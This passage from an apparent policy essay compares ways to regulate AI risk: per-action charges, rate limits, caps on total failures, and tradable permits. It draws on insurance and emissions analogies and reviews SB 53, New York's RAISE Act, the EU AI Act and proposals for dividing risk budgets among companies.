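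Data from actual customers are less encouraging. Metromile, an American start-up, typically charged $29 a month plus 6 cents a mile. *Selection and Unraveling in Automobile Insurance* (Berry, Gillingham and Levinsohn, 2019), a preliminary draft, compares people's driving before and after they bought this insurance. The customers already drove less than average, and there was little sign that they cut back further. They may have reduced their driving earlier, when they first agreed to test the company's tracking device.

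If AI insurance worked the same way, firms with few agents would choose to pay per action, while heavy users would keep flat premiums. The per-action charge would then have little effect on the firms responsible for most of the actions. But flat premiums would have to rise as light users left, which could eventually push heavy users to switch too. In simulations by Berry and colleagues, this process could replace conventional car insurance under realistic conditions.

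Car insurance also provides evidence of moral hazard. Cohen and Dehejia, in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that wider insurance cover led to more road deaths. No-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for accidents, raised deaths by about 6 per cent. *On the Road Again* likewise found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum cover that drivers must buy. Neither result shows how much of the increase came from careless driving rather than extra miles driven.

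A 5 per cent cut in use would offset only about 5 per cent growth, and AI use has grown by far more than that in a year. Firms may respond to a charge per action more than drivers respond to a charge per mile, since a firm can cancel a low-value task more easily than a commuter can move house. Insurers could count agents' actions from software logs, which is easier than judging how careful a firm is.

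### Limits on rates and caps on totals

If a regulator limits the rate of pollution instead of the total, total pollution can rise with output. Suppose power companies generate 100 million megawatt-hours a year and emit 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. A limit of 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour and a cap of 50 million tonnes allow the same emissions at that output. If output doubles, the rate limit allows 100 million tonnes, but the cap still allows 50 million, so companies under the cap must halve their emissions per megawatt-hour.

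A rate limit can even encourage growth, as Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, citing earlier work on emissions. A company that emits 60 million tonnes from 100 million megawatt-hours is above a limit of 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour. It can comply by adding 20 million megawatt-hours of wind power, without cutting emissions. An AI firm could do the same with easy tasks. If its agents fail on 10 of 1,000 difficult tasks and the limit is one failure in 500, the firm can comply by adding 4,000 trivial tasks that never fail, while still having the same 10 failures.

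Rate limits resemble the negligence rule, because a firm that complies pays nothing for the harm that remains. A tax on every tonne of pollution resembles strict liability, because each additional unit of output costs more if it pollutes. Of the three, only a cap guarantees a particular total, if the regulator can enforce it, but nobody knows in advance how much compliance will cost firms.

Some proposals would cap computing. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests a yearly limit on the computing used to run AI for consumers, with allowances that companies could trade. The limit is mainly meant to improve efficiency, not safety. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a plan by Larsen and colleagues under which countries would cap their total production of computing hardware and robots, and auction the permits.

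A cap on computing would not limit the number of failures. If each agent action needed a tenth as much computing, companies' agents could take ten times as many actions under the same cap.

### What current AI rules limit

Current AI rules mostly limit neither the failure rate nor the total number of failures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks based on capability thresholds, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as triggers for stronger security and controls on release. These thresholds depend on how dangerous a model's capabilities are, not on how many tasks it will perform.

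Companies also tend to judge risks one at a time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that rules for accepting the combined risk are often missing or only implied. A company that accepted ten independent risks, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, would have a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one disaster that year.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover catastrophic risks, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises as risks of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In California the $1 billion must come from a single incident, so a thousand separate incidents of $5 million each would not count, despite totalling $5 billion. SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, but it sets no safety level that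 every developer must meet.

The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers (November 2026). Revenue usually grows with use, so the amount of use helps determine which companies the law covers, but the law doesn't limit the total harm they may do. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The reports could give regulators a yearly count of the worst incidents, but neither law limits how many may occur.

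The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The accompanying code of practice asks companies to define risk tiers by capability and lets them add estimates of risk. The European Commission can also consider how many users a model has when deciding whether to classify it as posing systemic risk, and the Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 business users has a high impact on the EU market. Wide use can therefore bring additional duties, but the Act doesn't limit the resulting harm.

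*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) warns that rules that consider only training can underestimate a model's effect on the world. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) criticises the Act's focus on the "most advanced" models, because a model could lose its classification when better ones appear, even if its use and risks had not changed. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that no major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. Without such a definition, a regulator cannot enforce a limit on either the rate or the total.

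### Proposals to limit total risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes defining acceptable risk directly, by how likely and how severe a harm is. The unit of the limit determines whether total risk can grow with use. American aviation standards allow failures that would prevent safe flight at most once per billion flight-hours, so the permitted total rises with hours flown, just as it rises with reactor-years under the nuclear target. A yearly limit for all of a company's agents would cap the total however much they were used.

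Koessler and colleagues do not want to rely on such limits yet, because estimates of AI risk are poor and companies would have an incentive to understate theirs. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Regulators could also have outside assessors check the estimates.

Anterola and colleagues apply this approach to cyberattacks with a formula much like H = N × p × s. They multiply the yearly number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each successful attack, then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. The result depends on who can use the model. In their illustration, keeping expected harm from a model capable of complex attacks below $1 billion a year would require reducing it to about 1.5 per cent of its level under open public access. They stress that this figure rests on rough assumptions. They found too little evidence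 to propose a number for biological weapons.

### Dividing a total among companies

Existing proposals for a "risk budget" mostly divide the risk within one company. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) would let a developer allocate its budget across capabilities, and *CENTRY* (2026) divides a system's budget among its data, hardware and models. A limit on each company's risk does not cap the total, because the number of companies can grow.

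Gan analyses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which each company is limited to 1 per cent existential risk per month. If one company stayed exactly at that limit for a year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 11 per cent. With five companies at the limit and independent risks, it would be 45 per cent. To keep the combined risk near 1 per cent a month, each of the five would have to stay at about 0.2 per cent, and if a sixth company joined, all of them would have to reduce their risk further.

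Rivals' products also make it hard to say how much risk one company adds. Suppose five companies sell similar models, and criminals can use any of them to do $1 billion of damage a year. Each company can say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because the criminals would switch to another. By that measure no company adds any risk, even though together they make the $1 billion of annual damage possible. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected systems in the baseline could lead each company to act recklessly because it expects the others to.

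Some harm can be attributed to two companies at once. If two firms each run 500 agents, just over half of the 499,500 possible pairs consist of one agent from each firm. If the agents in such a pair clashed, a regulator would have to decide which firm's budget the harm should count against. It would face a similar choice when a fault in one developer's model causes failures at thousands of customers.

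Any way of dividing a cap on AI use among companies favours some of them. Shares based on past use reward the companies that expanded fastest before the cap, while equal shares give a small start-up the same allowance as the largest developer. An auction avoids both problems but favours the companies with the most money. Charging for each failure requires no shares, but total use can still grow.

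Tradable permits would work best for harms that a regulator can count, such as wrong payments or deleted databases. If one company can prevent a failure for $1,000 and another for $5,000, the second can buy a permit from the first, and the total number of failures stays the same at a lower cost. For catastrophes, a regulator cannot wait to count failures, so any cap would depend on estimates made before the harm occurs.
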